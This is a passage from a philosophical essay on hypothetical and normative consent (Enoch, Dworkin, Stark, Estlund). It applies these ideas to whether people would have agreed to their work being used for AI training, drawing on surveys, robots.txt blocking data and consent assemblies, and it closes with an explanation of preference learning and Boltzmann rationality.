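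The reply is relevant if the defence is that consent isn't needed, because then the value of the data is part of the justification. A donated organ may save someone who would otherwise die, and the donor has no further use for it, so it seems plausible that refusing to donate is wrong. It is much less plausible that the blogger does wrong by keeping her bird pictures out of a commercial image generator, so a developer can't simply reuse Saunders's argument from normative consent. It would have to argue that the benefits of training outweigh her interest in deciding, or that she never had a right to forbid it. The case for using people's scans to train a model that helps doctors find tumours would be stronger than the case for using her pictures to train an image generator, although scans are also far more private.

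How much the benefits depend on an opt-out rule is partly an empirical question. Without one, developers could still train on licensed material, works out of copyright and whatever people volunteered, but the resulting models might be somewhat worse or much worse. They might be especially bad in languages with few speakers, where losing even a little text matters. That would be a serious drawback, and a developer could reasonably cite it to defend the rule, but it gives the developer little reason to resist any particular objection. Removing one woman's photographs will hardly affect a model trained on a billion images, so the developer will struggle to find compelling grounds for keeping them when she objects.

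A platform such as Instagram can ask its own users, so it could instead give them a mandated choice about training. It would lose the posts of people who said no and of people who never came back, but it would no longer have to guess what everyone else wanted. It can hardly argue that asking is impossible, only that too many users might refuse. A developer that scrapes millions of sites can't ask most of the people concerned, so it has to choose between an opt-out rule and much less data.

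## What hypothetical consent can and cannot justify

People sometimes defend acting without someone's consent by claiming that the person would have consented. Enoch begins with three cases in which this seems natural. An unconscious patient arrives at an emergency room and needs a blood transfusion to survive. She can't consent, but would have if she had been awake. A bystander holds a man back from an unsafe bridge because they share no language and there is no time to find an interpreter. And a state claims authority over citizens who never accepted it, on the grounds that they would have if they had been rational.

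The bridge example comes loosely from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), though Mill didn't appeal to hypothetical consent there. He thought that holding the man back was no real infringement of his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river.

In *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, Stark (2000) warns against confusing hypothetical consent with actual consent to something that may never happen. Someone who agrees to drive a friend to the airport if the friend's car is still at the garage has actually consented, whereas the unconscious patient hasn't consented to anything, even conditionally.

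### A contract that nobody made

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known objection to hypothetical consent in response to John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined an "original position" in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own talents, tastes or ambitions. He argued that they would choose equal liberties for everyone and allow inequalities of wealth and power only where these benefit the worst off. In *The Original Position*, Dworkin accepted this for the sake of argument, but wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all" and asked why it should matter to real people, who never made the choice.

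An actual contract is a reason to enforce its terms, beyond the reasons people had for signing it. If a man misjudges his interests and signs a bad deal, his signature is still a strong reason to hold him to it. Dworkin argues that a hypothetical signature provides no such additional reason.

In Dworkin's main example, two people playing poker find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One suggests throwing the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is going to win. He would certainly have agreed to throw it in if someone had raised the possibility before the game, but Dworkin thinks this shows only that the solution is fair and sensible. If the player could show that it was unfair, the fact that he would have agreed would leave him nothing further to answer. Sometimes hypothetical agreement doesn't even indicate fairness. The player might have accepted an unwelcome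 rule because he badly wanted to play, in which case he is lucky that nobody insisted on it.

Dworkin also imagines owning a painting without knowing its value. On Monday he would have accepted $100 for it. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody could reasonably ask a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

Dworkin makes an exception for the unconscious patient. If there is every reason to think that a bleeding man would agree to a transfusion, that helps to justify it, even if he later has a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. Dworkin explains that the man's will already favoured the transfusion when the doctor acted, so the man lost nothing by not being consulted. The buyer of the painting, by contrast, wants a sale on Wednesday because the owner would have agreed to one on Monday.

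Timing can't be the whole explanation, though. Suppose the buyer had let himself into the house on Monday while the owner was out, taken the painting and left $100 on the table. The owner was willing to sell at that moment, but the buyer still had no right to take the painting. By not being consulted, the owner lost the chance to decide.

Dworkin used hypothetical reasoning in his own theory of justice, as Clayton (2015) points out in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning*, so he can't have thought that hypothetical choices are useless in political philosophy. He objects to treating such choices as binding. Enoch makes the same point in terms of normative powers, which have their usual effect only when someone exercises them.

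### Whether the reasons do all the work

The poker example also suggests that whatever would have made someone agree can justify the act by itself. Enoch calls his version of this objection the Transitivity Argument. For the unconscious patient, it has these five steps:

1. The doctor may give the transfusion in virtue of the fact that the patient would have consented.
2. She would have consented in virtue of her underlying reasons, such as wanting to live and caring about particular people and projects.
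3. "In virtue of" is transitive: if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. So the doctor may give the transfusion in virtue of her underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

It would be hard to reject step 2 by claiming that she would have consented for no reason. We ask what she would say if she were awake, or what the man at the bridge would say if he were informed, because people respond better to the relevant considerations when they are awake and informed.

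Step 3 is a little more vulnerable, because "in virtue of" might mean different things in the first two steps. Suppose she would have accepted the transfusion only because her horoscope recommended it. The horoscope would explain her answer causally, but it wouldn't justify anything the doctor did. Enoch accepts that the argument may fail in cases like this. The argument is harder to reject when applied to the state, because a rational citizen's reasons for agreeing are presumably good.

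A defender could make the weaker claim that hypothetical consent is only evidence that an act is permissible. In an example Dougherty suggested to Enoch, someone gently touches a sleeping train passenger to wake him at the last stop. Thinking that the passenger would have agreed may simply be a quick way to see that waking him is all right. But actual consent often does more than provide evidence, and hypothetical consent apparently does too in the emergency room.

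Enoch accepts the argument through step 4 but denies that step 5 follows. Biological facts depend on chemical facts, which depend on physical ones. The same reasoning would therefore imply that chemistry explains nothing in biology, which is plainly false. Solubility in water is multiply realizable, meaning that several different physical structures might make a substance soluble. If any of those structures would have had the same effect on an organism, the substance's solubility explains the effect better than its particular structure does.

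Hypothetical consent could work similarly. The patient might have agreed because she feared death, trusted doctors blindly, felt a duty to her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. Suppose the transfusion is permissible whenever she would have agreed, whatever her reason, and generally not otherwise. Then her hypothetical consent explains why it is permissible better than any one of those reasons does.

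This reply defeats an objection but doesn't yet show that hypothetical consent matters, and Enoch admits that the reply works better for some hypothetical conditions than others. We don't care why the man would have stayed off the bridge if he had known about the danger, only that he would have. But asking what a citizen would accept if he were rational seems to mean asking what he has good reason to accept, and then those reasons may provide all the justification after all. Enoch adds that this problem may not arise if being rational means only pursuing one's own ends effectively.

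Enoch argues that hypothetical consent matters by comparing two unconscious patients who need blood transfusions. One would have agreed to the transfusion, while the other is a Christian Scientist who objects on religious grounds. Even if surviving would be equally good for both, there seems to be an objection to giving the Christian Scientist blood that doesn't apply to the other patient. Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested that surviving in this way would be bad for the believer. Enoch replies that the believer might accept that it would be good for her and still think it forbidden, just as many people think it's wrong to tell a profitable lie.

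### Will, reason and the test for idealizing

Jeremy Waldron distinguished two kinds of theory. In one, consent matters because it engages a person's will, and in the other, because it shows what she has reason to accept. In a passage that Stark quotes, he observed that when we ask what people would accept instead of what they do accept, we "shift our emphasis away from the will" and towards their reasons.

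Enoch uses this contrast to pose a dilemma for anyone who defends hypothetical consent. Dworkin's objection is strongest if hypothetical consent matters because of the person's will, since she never exercised her will. If it matters because of her reasons, the Transitivity Argument is strongest, since those reasons could justify the act without appeal to hypothetical consent.

To escape the dilemma, Enoch proposes a general test for when a philosopher may replace something actual with something hypothetical. Suppose a philosopher thinks that being red is looking red. A white wall can look red at sunset, so she revises her view to say that being red is looking red to normal observers in good light. The revision is legitimate only if it fits her reason for connecting colour with appearances. If she cared about how things look to actual observers, she is just dodging the counterexample. Hypothetical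 water fails the test because we want water to quench our thirst, and hypothetical water can't do that.

To apply the test to consent, we have to know why actual consent matters in a particular case and whether hypothetical consent could satisfy the same concern. Enoch expects the answer to vary by context.

### Five patients

Enoch imagines two conscious patients who refuse a transfusion, a Christian Scientist because of her religion and a man because he is terrified of needles. Two others are unconscious but would have refused for the same reasons if awake. The fifth, the original unconscious patient, would happily have agreed.

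Enoch thinks a doctor may give blood to the willing unconscious patient and to the unconscious man with the needle phobia. He is unsure about the other cases, but he is confident that treating the Christian Scientist is worse than treating the man with the phobia, whether or not they are awake.

His judgment about the unconscious anxious man is surprising, because the man would have said no. A doctor who went by predicted consent would have to treat the man the same way as the unconscious Christian Scientist. Asking what they would have agreed to if rational doesn't distinguish them either, since we can suppose that he would then have lost his phobia and she her religion.

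Enoch doesn't think the difference between the two cases is that the anxious man will probably be grateful afterwards. The woman's religion might forbid accepting blood without teaching that it is bad to have received it, so she could wake up content, and treating her would still have been more objectionable than treating him. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues more generally that consent has to come before the act. A theft remains a theft even if the owner later approves of it, and people's rights would protect them very little if others could act first and wait to see how they felt.

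Enoch explains the difference by how deep each objection goes, drawing on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's emphasis on people's desires about their own desires. The anxious man wants to avoid the needle, but he may also wish that he weren't afraid and that fear didn't govern what he does. The Christian Scientist wants to keep her commitment and act on it, and it is part of how she sees herself. Once the anxious man is unconscious, nobody has to hold him down, and the main problem with treating him disappears. The Christian Scientist still has her commitment when she is unconscious, and acting against it is an attack on who she is.

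Enoch's hypothetical conditions bring out a person's deep commitments and filter out desires she doesn't identify with. This gives a lot of power to whoever does the filtering. A doctor who wants to treat a patient has a motive to classify her refusal as mere anxiety, and some people with phobias may regard their caution as sensible. Enoch recognises that we may not want the state diagnosing its citizens' commitments, but he treats that as a later, political question, although the problem seems to arise in hospitals too.

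One could also object that deep commitments now provide all the justification and hypothetical consent adds none. Enoch replies that a person's commitments, whatever they are, largely determine what she would agree to under these conditions, so the two accounts are very close. A devout Jehovah's Witness would refuse the transfusion too, and the doctor would have the same reason to respect her refusal without accepting either religion. This also partly answers Waldron's contrast, because the doctor is responding to something about the believer's will even if the believer has no good reason to refuse.

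The two accounts give different answers about a weak-willed Christian Scientist, who is deeply committed to his religion but would give in and ask for a transfusion if he were awake and facing death. When he is unconscious, his commitments count against the transfusion, but his hypothetical consent supports it. Enoch admits he doesn't know what the doctor should do. He thinks this patient differs from both a steadfast believer and a patient with no religious objection, which suggests that commitments and hypothetical consent both matter. That is a fairly weak basis for giving hypothetical consent a role of its own, and Enoch is tempted to say he no longer cares which account wins.

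Both accounts apply only to people who already have commitments. Gunderson argues that we can often say what a formerly competent patient would have agreed to because we know her values, and that we can guess about a stranger in an emergency because most people want doctors to save their lives. We can't do this for people who will be born several generations from now. A person could reject even a benefit such as greater intelligence, for instance because it provokes envy. Gunderson concludes that decisions about altering future people's genes should rest on grounds other than hypothetical consent.

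### Having the final say

Enoch distinguishes nonalienation, which is living in line with one's deep commitments, from sovereignty, which is having the final say. In his example, he asks his daughter for the salt at dinner, and she won't pass it because she worries about his health. He knows the risks and asks again. If she still refuses, she violates his autonomy, because how much salt he eats is his decision even though it has nothing to do with his deep commitments.

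Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, observes that sovereignty and living by one's own commitments often go together, but that a government can infringe someone's sovereignty even by imposing a policy that fits her commitments perfectly. He thinks both values help explain why consent matters, but he ties consent more closely to sovereignty, because having the power to consent is nearly the same as having the final word.

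Enoch applies his test for idealizing and concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes serve nonalienation, because doctors can treat an unconscious person according to her commitments, but that it can't serve sovereignty. If the decision about the salt is the man's to make, what he would have decided in other circumstances doesn't count, because he has actually decided.

For the patients, including one who is awake and agrees, these are the concerns that count against the transfusion:

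| Patient | Awake | Unconscious |
|---|---|---|
| Christian Scientist | Sovereignty and nonalienation | Nonalienation |
| Patient afraid of needles | Sovereignty | Neither, or very little |
| Patient with no objection | Neither | Neither |

Where sovereignty matters most, hypothetical consent can't replace actual consent. Enoch's clearest example is sex. When someone has said no, it is no defence that she would have said yes in other circumstances, even if her refusal came from a desire she doesn't identify with. He thinks political authority is similar. A dictatorship that governed according to everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictatorship, because the people would have no say. So he thinks attempts to base the state's authority on hypothetical consent are hopeless.

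Enoch allows that sovereignty may involve a little idealizing. If a composer makes an obvious slip in a score, an editor who corrects it is arguably respecting her decision about the music. But if she is there and insists it isn't a mistake, he can't claim to respect her sovereignty by changing it.

He also doesn't think hypothetical consent matters only if it makes an act permissible. Someone who thinks boxing is wrong will probably still think it's worse to punch a person who never agreed to fight. Hypothetical consent might likewise make an act less wrong without making it permissible.

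### The colleague's book

Enoch doesn't say much about why sovereignty stops mattering in the same way once a patient is unconscious. One simple explanation is that sovereignty matters only when the person is there to decide, but an example from Japa Pallikkathayil, which Enoch mentions in a footnote, counts against this. A colleague who is away would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but he would resent your borrowing it without his actual consent.

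The colleague would say yes if asked, but he wants people to wait until they have asked him. This is consistent, because how he would answer is a different matter from what he wants people to do when they haven't asked. The unconscious patient would also say yes if asked, but she almost certainly wants doctors to save her life even when they can't ask her.

Waiting would also preserve the colleague's sovereignty, since he can decide about the book when he gets back. It wouldn't preserve the patient's, because she will die before she can decide anything. Neither treating her nor leaving her untreated gives her the final say, so it makes sense for the doctor to go by her commitments. The bystander at the bridge can preserve the man's sovereignty by holding on to him until an interpreter arrives. If the man then hears about the bridge and still wants to cross, the bystander can no longer claim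 that he would have agreed.

To deal with the book, Enoch suggests we might ask what a person's ideal adviser would recommend for him as he actually is. The colleague's adviser would presumably tell you to leave the book alone, and the patient's would tell the doctor to go ahead. These are the right answers, but an adviser's recommendation is not the person's own consent, even hypothetically. This test also makes the objection to taking the book depend on how much the colleague cares about being asked. If he were very easygoing, his adviser might tell you to take it. Taking it would then do him little or no harm, but he still wouldn't have given you permission.

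### Stark on reasons and enforcement

Stark defends a more modest role for hypothetical consent. If she agrees to pay someone $25 to weed her garden, he has a right to the money, but if he weeds it without asking, he has no such right, even if she would have agreed to pay. She concludes that only actual consent licenses enforcement, but that hypothetical agreement can show that a person has reason to follow a principle of her own accord.

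Stark thinks that hypothetical agreement is enough for much moral philosophy. T. M. Scanlon, for example, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. It doesn't matter that this agreement never took place, because nobody thinks hurting people is wrong only for those who have agreed not to do it.

In politics, Stark separates the legitimacy of a state's principles from anyone's obligation to obey them. The Canadian government may well be legitimate, but as an American she doesn't normally have to obey it. She thinks the choices of ideal agents can show which political principles are justified, but that enforcing those principles on real people needs a separate justification. She reads Rawls this way. He based the requirement to obey on a natural duty to support just institutions, which he didn't think people take on voluntarily.

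Rawls, however, argued for that duty on the ground that people in the original position would choose it. A critic could therefore say that hypothetical agreement still helps to justify force, though less directly. Stark's best reply is probably that the state enforces many moral duties that nobody agreed to, such as the duty not to assault people. That's reasonable, but it means that the state's right to use force doesn't come from consent of any kind.

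Stark also answers the objection that hypothetical consent adds no justification beyond the reasons for agreeing. On her reading of Rawls, principles are just because ideal agents would choose them by a fair procedure, not because they were already just. A fair lottery is somewhat similar, since no independent standard determines who ought to win. But a lottery has to take place before anyone is entitled to the prize. Stark notes that Rawls also thought purely procedural justice requires an actual procedure, and she says that his imagined choosers only represent one. So an opponent can still ask why an imagined procedure should make principles just.

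Enoch takes Stark to hold that a person's hypothetical consent may affect her own reasons but never directly changes how others may treat her. If so, Stark's view seems too narrow for the emergency room, because the unconscious Christian Scientist's likely refusal gives the doctor a reason not to treat her. Stark's view is more convincing when someone wants to collect a debt or make a person obey.

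### Estlund and wrongful refusals

Estlund, whose theory of normative consent Saunders used to defend opt-out organ donation, offers an explanation of why the cases of the patient and the citizen are so different. When doctors ask what an unconscious patient would have agreed to, they rely on his actual attitudes. In Estlund's example, surgeons can stop a saxophonist's disease only by removing the fingers of his left hand. If they don't operate, he will be able to go on playing, but the disease will spread and he will never sing again. They should go by what he cares about, because he would have decided on that basis. Rawls, by contrast, gives everyone in the original position the same artificial aims, so what a particular person would choose there reveals very little about that person.

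Estlund's own theory depends on what people ought to agree to. He points out that under consent theories, a yes extracted by threats counts for nothing, but any refusal blocks authority, however bad the reasons for it. He sees no reason why refusals shouldn't have to meet standards too. So on his view, the passenger's wrongful refusal after the plane crash is void, and the passenger is under the flight attendant's authority as if he had agreed.

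Estlund thinks this holds even if nobody asks the passenger to agree. If his refusal would have been void anyway, asking him wouldn't have let him opt out.

Enoch considers this theory especially vulnerable to the Transitivity Argument because its hypothetical condition is that the person does what morality requires. The passenger ought to accept the attendant's authority because people are hurt and someone has to organise the rescue, and those facts seem sufficient to explain why he must do as she tells him. Estlund answers that a requirement to consent can have its own grounds and still partly ground the authority. He is right that step 4 of the argument doesn't rule this out, but he still has to show what the requirement adds to an explanation that already includes the injuries and the need for someone to take charge.

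Hagemeier (2022), in *The Nullity of Non-Consent Revisited*, objects that voiding a refusal is not enough to establish authority. The treatment of coerced consent supports him. When someone says yes at gunpoint, we treat the yes as having no effect, not as a no, and look for some other source of permission. If we treat a wrongful refusal the same way, it has no effect either, but nobody has yet said yes.

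Many wrongful refusals are still binding. If someone refuses out of meanness to lend a neighbour a ladder, the neighbour still may not take it. In Estlund's own clearest case, someone withdraws consent to sex merely to hurt a partner, and the partner must still stop.

Estlund replies that people may have a stronger interest in controlling what others do to them than in avoiding duties to obey. That might explain why a wrongful refusal still makes even a gentle touch impermissible but doesn't release the passenger from the duty to help the injured. Yet a theory of political authority also has to explain the duty to pay taxes, which can take a large share of someone's income. It is hard to see why a wrongful refusal should protect someone from a light touch on the arm but not from taxation. Estlund acknowledges that he has not yet explained when a wrongful refusal offers protection and when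 it doesn't.

Estlund originally saw it as an advantage that normative consent keeps some connection with a person's will. In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, Estlund (2011) reports Henry Richardson's objection that requiring this connection seems to depend on the value of autonomy. If it does, sovereignty presumably matters too, and a theory that overrides people's refusals is an odd way to respect it. In later work, Estlund grants that the distinctive part of his view is in one respect opposed to basing authority on people's wills, since it denies moral force to some of their actual choices. He thinks the theory can do without the connection. On that version, the passenger has to help the injured whatever he wants or would have said, because refusing would be wrong.

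## Whether people would have agreed to AI training if asked

A developer that trained on people's work without permission may say that those people would have agreed if asked. Nobody can assess this claim without knowing what request the developer has in mind.

Suppose a novelist publishes short stories on her own website, free to read. If asked, she would let a university train a research model on them, provided it promised to give the model away. She would refuse if a company asked to use them, unpaid, to train a commercial system that writes competing stories, but she would agree if it offered her $2,000. Her answers are consistent because the three offers are different. But the company trained its system on her stories without asking or paying her.

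### Which answer counts

Her third answer doesn't support the company, because she was agreeing to an offer of $2,000. The imagined question has to describe what the developer actually did, including what it paid. Otherwise a developer could justify almost any use by imagining a generous enough offer. The relevant answer here is the one about unpaid commercial use, and she would have said no to that.

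Suppose the company now sends her $2,000. She has still lost the chance to decide, like the owner whose painting the buyer took for $100, and she might have held out for $5,000. If she would drop her refusal for a fee, it probably doesn't reflect a deep commitment. Her complaint is then mainly about what Enoch calls sovereignty, which hypothetical consent can't protect. If a writer would refuse at any price, the company can't appeal to hypothetical consent.

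Whether she would have said yes to the university also depends on what it would have told her. She might have refused if she had known that companies can build products on a research model that anyone may download. Her informed answer seems the right one to use, because we imagine asking her in order to find out what she would decide about the real use. But she might also have been persuaded by learning that her forty stories would make no detectable difference to the system, or that it would help people who can't afford a translator. The developer can't choose which of these facts she hears. If nobody could foresee the later uses, the university would have had to tell her so for the question to be fair, and some people who would agree to research would not agree to unforeseeable uses.

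It also matters whether she answers alone or with other writers. If she answers alone, she knows the company can manage without her stories, so refusing would cost her $2,000 and do little to protect her. If all novelists decided together, refusing might keep the competing system off the market or get everyone a better price. She could consistently accept the private offer and vote against the collective one. So what each writer would have accepted alone doesn't show what writers would have accepted as a group.

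### What people say in surveys

Survey questions are rarely about a particular offer. In the 2026 survey, most of the public opposed training without explicit consent, and in a 2023 Authors Guild survey cited in *FicSim* (2025), 96% of authors opposed the use of their work for AI training without their explicit consent. Both surveys were about a general rule, so the novelist could agree with both majorities and still accept the $2,000.

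In *Foregrounding Artist Opinions*, Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues (2024) asked 459 artists about payment. About 51% didn't need any, but the most common single answer, at 22.8%, was that the artist needed no profit as long as no for-profit company profited either. Quoting only the 51% to defend commercial training would badly misrepresent these artists.

*When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) reports 252 artists' answers to the question "What type of compensation would you consider fair?" Of these artists, 22.2% wanted no compensation but ruled out for-profit use, 19.8% would donate their work freely, 8.7% chose a flat fee, and 9.9% rejected every option listed. The willing donors, a fifth of the sample, come closest to giving the consent a commercial developer would need to use work without paying. Even this share may overstate agreement, because people can name fair compensation for a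 use they would rather forbid. The questions also closely resemble those of Lovato and colleagues, so the results may not be independent evidence.

Interviews suggest that a fee would persuade some writers to agree but not others. *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* (Gero, Desai and colleagues, 2024) asked 33 writers under what conditions, if any, they would consent. The writers were more concerned with "power imbalances than the technology itself", so who is asking may matter as much as what the system does. In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025), all 20 of the artists, writers and programmers interviewed wanted payment if developers used their work, though payment might not be enough for personal projects. Most of the queer and disabled fiction writers in *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024) would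 clearly prefer to refuse, because they have professional and ethical objections that aren't only about money.

Nearly all the people in these smaller studies do creative work, and many have an income to protect. Someone who reviewed a restaurant online in 2014 may care much less. Most people whose words are in training data could well agree if asked, but surveys of artists and novelists can't show that.

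### What site owners do

Behaviour might be better evidence than survey answers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024), a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, which audits AI training data, examined about 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three public training datasets. It used archived pages to trace changes since 2016 in the sites' terms of service and robots.txt files, which site owners use to ask crawlers to stay out. In mid-2023, sites that fully barred at least one AI organisation's crawler supplied about 1% of the text in the datasets. By April 2024, they supplied 5–7%. Among the largest and best-maintained sources, the share rose in a year from under 3% to between 20% and 33%.

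The rise in refusals began just after OpenAI and Google announced names that sites could use to refuse AI training, so it is risky to read the earlier silence as agreement. Longpre and colleagues explicitly do not claim that it was. Many of these refusals came too late for existing datasets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, sampled an educational dataset and found that over 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from domains that had since barred the crawler that collected it. The owners of these domains might have agreed if asked at the time, as a developer could argue, but many of them would have been answering before they knew what training was for.

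Later counts vary enormously with the kind of site. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular sites, while Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, sampled software and financial start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator. These are the shares that block GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler:

| Sites | Date | Blocking GPTBot | Source |
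|---|---|---|---|
| Top million | September 2025 | 10.6% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Top thousand | September 2025 | 25.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 3,668 news outlets | 2025 | 34.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 569 start-ups | October 2026 | 1.9% | Mehri and colleagues |
| Top 10,000 (6,368 with readable files) | November 2026 | 16.8% | AnswerIndex |

News outlets sell what they write, while start-ups want customers and chatbots to find them. The start-ups' low figure also mostly reflects the lack of a stated choice about AI crawlers, since 82.1% of them name none. Cloudflare (2025), which manages robots.txt files for millions of sites, interprets the absence of a signal about AI use as "no expressed preference".

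Like the novelist, some site owners who refuse free use by AI companies accept paid use. In *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (Brookings, 2025), a publisher's representative says the company blocks AI firms unless they agree to a licence. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that 484 popular sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024, and many of these belonged to publishers that had announced deals with OpenAI. Other owners have different reasons for blocking. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) connects the newspaper's new policy with the volume of bot traffic, which now rivals traffic from human readers.

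The larger problem is that site owners are often not the authors. Stack Exchange, which runs question-and-answer sites, made a deal with OpenAI, but its users wrote the answers. Liu and colleagues also examined over 1,100 artists' websites, most of them on hosting services that don't let artists edit the robots.txt file. All the artists' sites hosted by Carbonmade barred AI crawlers and none of those hosted by ArtStation did, so an artist's apparent preference would change if she moved her portfolio from one to the other.

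In the same study, over 97% of 203 artists wanted a way to block crawlers, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. The researchers recruited artists through professional and social networks, so the sample may overrepresent people who were already worried about AI. That could inflate the 97% figure but lower the 59% figure, since worried artists are presumably more likely than others to have heard of robots.txt.

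### From a majority to a person

Suppose a perfect survey showed that 60% of authors would agree to unpaid commercial training. Out of a million authors, 400,000 would have refused, or 50,000 if agreement were 95%. In either case, the majority's agreement doesn't give a developer permission to use the work of those who would have refused.

A majority can bind a minority when both belong to a body that has the authority to decide by vote, such as a board moving a meeting. Authors don't join such a body by putting up a website. Training also doesn't require one decision for everyone, because a developer can use the work of people who agree and leave out the rest. If the developer doesn't know who agrees, the 60% estimate can't be used to identify them. The developer would have to ask each author, which would make the estimate unnecessary.

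Even the 600,000 have not actually consented. Some may be like the colleague who would gladly lend his book but wants people to ask first.

### A rule that everyone would accept

A better defence of training is that people would agree to a general rule allowing it on public work, because everyone benefits from the resulting systems and most people give up very little. This defence doesn't depend on the novelist, or anyone else, having waived a right. People accept many rules that sometimes go against them, and the novelist's refusal would be no more of an objection than a driver's wish to ignore the speed limit. This fits Stark's view that hypothetical agreement can justify principles without binding particular people, although if the Transitivity Argument is right, the benefits might justify the rule by themselves.

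The defence works only if the rule benefits everyone. An illustrator who loses half her commissions may be worse off even with cheap translation and free tutoring. A defender could reply that people should choose the rule without knowing whether they are illustrators, as in Rawls's original position. But people choosing that way would compare several rules. They might prefer to let universities train freely and make companies pay, which would suit many of the artists in the surveys. A developer therefore has to compare free commercial training with these alternatives, not just with having no AI, and show that it is better even for the people who do worst under it.

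Critics can also reply that developers could have asked. The researchers who built *FicSim*, a dataset of fan fiction, wrote to each author individually, invited them to sign a consent form and let them withdraw at any time. The novelist's email address is on her website, so the company could have asked her instead of guessing her answer. If it didn't write to her because it expected her to refuse or ask for payment, it didn't believe she would have agreed to what it did.

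This reply is weaker for much of the web. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) points out that an author's name alone isn't enough to pay her, and that the web would need better standards for recording authorship. So the case for a general permission is stronger for an anonymous forum post than for the novelist's stories. People choosing a rule for everyone might well require developers to ask wherever asking is easy.

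### Asking a group

One way to find out what rule people would accept is to ask a panel of them. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this through consent assemblies, modelled on the citizens' assemblies that have debated abortion in Ireland and climate policy in France. A regulator or company would submit a written request describing a use of data, the reasons for it and its likely effects. Organisers would invite a random sample of the population and draw a panel from those who volunteered, balanced by age, gender and other characteristics, perhaps including attitudes to privacy.

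The panel would hear from and question companies, lawyers and campaign groups, then discuss the request. It could accept the use, reject it or accept it on conditions, such as a limit on which companies may have the data. The proposal recommends forwarding only decisions that at least 75% of the panel support. A new panel would meet if the technology or the law changed.

In an invented case in the paper, a start-up offers to pay platforms for images that users uploaded before they could have foreseen generative AI. The panel refuses. It includes people who never used the platforms, because they may appear in other people's photographs. The case illustrates the procedure but is not evidence of what a real panel would decide.

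Members of an assembly would at least know what offer they were answering, including who wanted the data and who would profit. They could allow research while making companies pay, which is roughly the novelist's position. An assembly would be a much better test of whether people accept a general rule than a developer's guess. Its answer could still depend on who chose the speakers, and Kyi and colleagues acknowledge that companies might try to manipulate assemblies.

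The panel's approval would not mean that the novelist had consented, however. She would probably not be a member, and up to a quarter of the members might have voted no. The proposal compares assemblies to unions and elected representatives, but workers generally join a union, and Hume's objections apply to the comparison with elected governments. Kyi and colleagues would let individuals opt out, and they suggest that assemblies could recommend defaults for people to accept or change. The company must not use the novelist's stories if she hears of the decision and opts out. But if she never hears of it, she still hasn't consented, and the company would have to rely on the assembly's authority to make the rule.

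## What past behaviour shows about preferences and permission

Preference learning uses people's past choices to estimate what they want, whereas surveys and assemblies ask them directly. Economists call wants inferred this way revealed preferences. For example, a shopper who takes pears when apples cost the same presumably prefers pears. Developers rely on this idea in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training a chatbot to give answers people like. They show people pairs of answers and ask which is better, train a second model to give the chosen answers higher scores, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

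Less deliberate behaviour can count as a choice too. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of behaviour around a robot as picking one option from a set. Someone who switches the robot off could have left it running, so she probably disliked what it was about to do. Shoes lined up by the front door are also evidence of what people want, because somebody took the trouble to line them up. On this approach, the photo blogger's posts, ratings and purchases since 2012 are all evidence of what she wants, though perhaps not of what she wants from AI developers.

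### The standard model of choice

People sometimes choose things they don't want, so a model of choice has to allow for mistakes. The usual one, called Boltzmann rationality after a formula in physics, says that the probability of choosing option c is proportional to exp(β·R(c)). Here exp is the exponential function, R(c) is the value the person puts on c, and β (beta) is how reliably she picks what she values. If β is zero, she picks at random, and as β grows, she becomes more and more likely to pick the option she values most. To get an actual probability, one divides by the total for all her options:

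P(c) = exp(β·R(c)) ÷ [the sum of exp(β·R) over every option]

Suppose a website shows the blogger a close-up of a kingfisher and a wide view of a marsh, and asks which she likes better. One hypothesis is that she values close-ups one unit more than wide views, and the other is that she values wide views one unit more. If β is 1, she would pick the close-up with probability 2.72 ÷ (2.72 + 1), or 0.73, under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second.

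She picks the close-up. That choice was 2.7 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, so by Bayes' rule the odds in favour of the first rise by a factor of 2.7. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the first now has a probability of 73%. If she picks a close-up again, the odds rise to 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%.

These numbers depend heavily on β. If the website had assumed a β of 5, it would have put the probability that she prefers close-ups at 99.3% after her first click, even if she had clicked the wrong picture by accident. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows that when someone has chosen badly, the likelihood of her true values falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. It finds that a low β is the safer assumption, and still a good one when the person chooses well.

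Her choices can't determine β, because the formula contains only the product of β and R. Doubling β and halving all her values would give exactly the same predictions. Reversing the sign of both would too, and would describe a woman who reliably picks what she likes least. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that even a rule of favouring simpler explanations doesn't exclude this absurd description. Inferring what people want from their behaviour therefore requires assumptions about how they choose.

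### What posting shows about AI reuse

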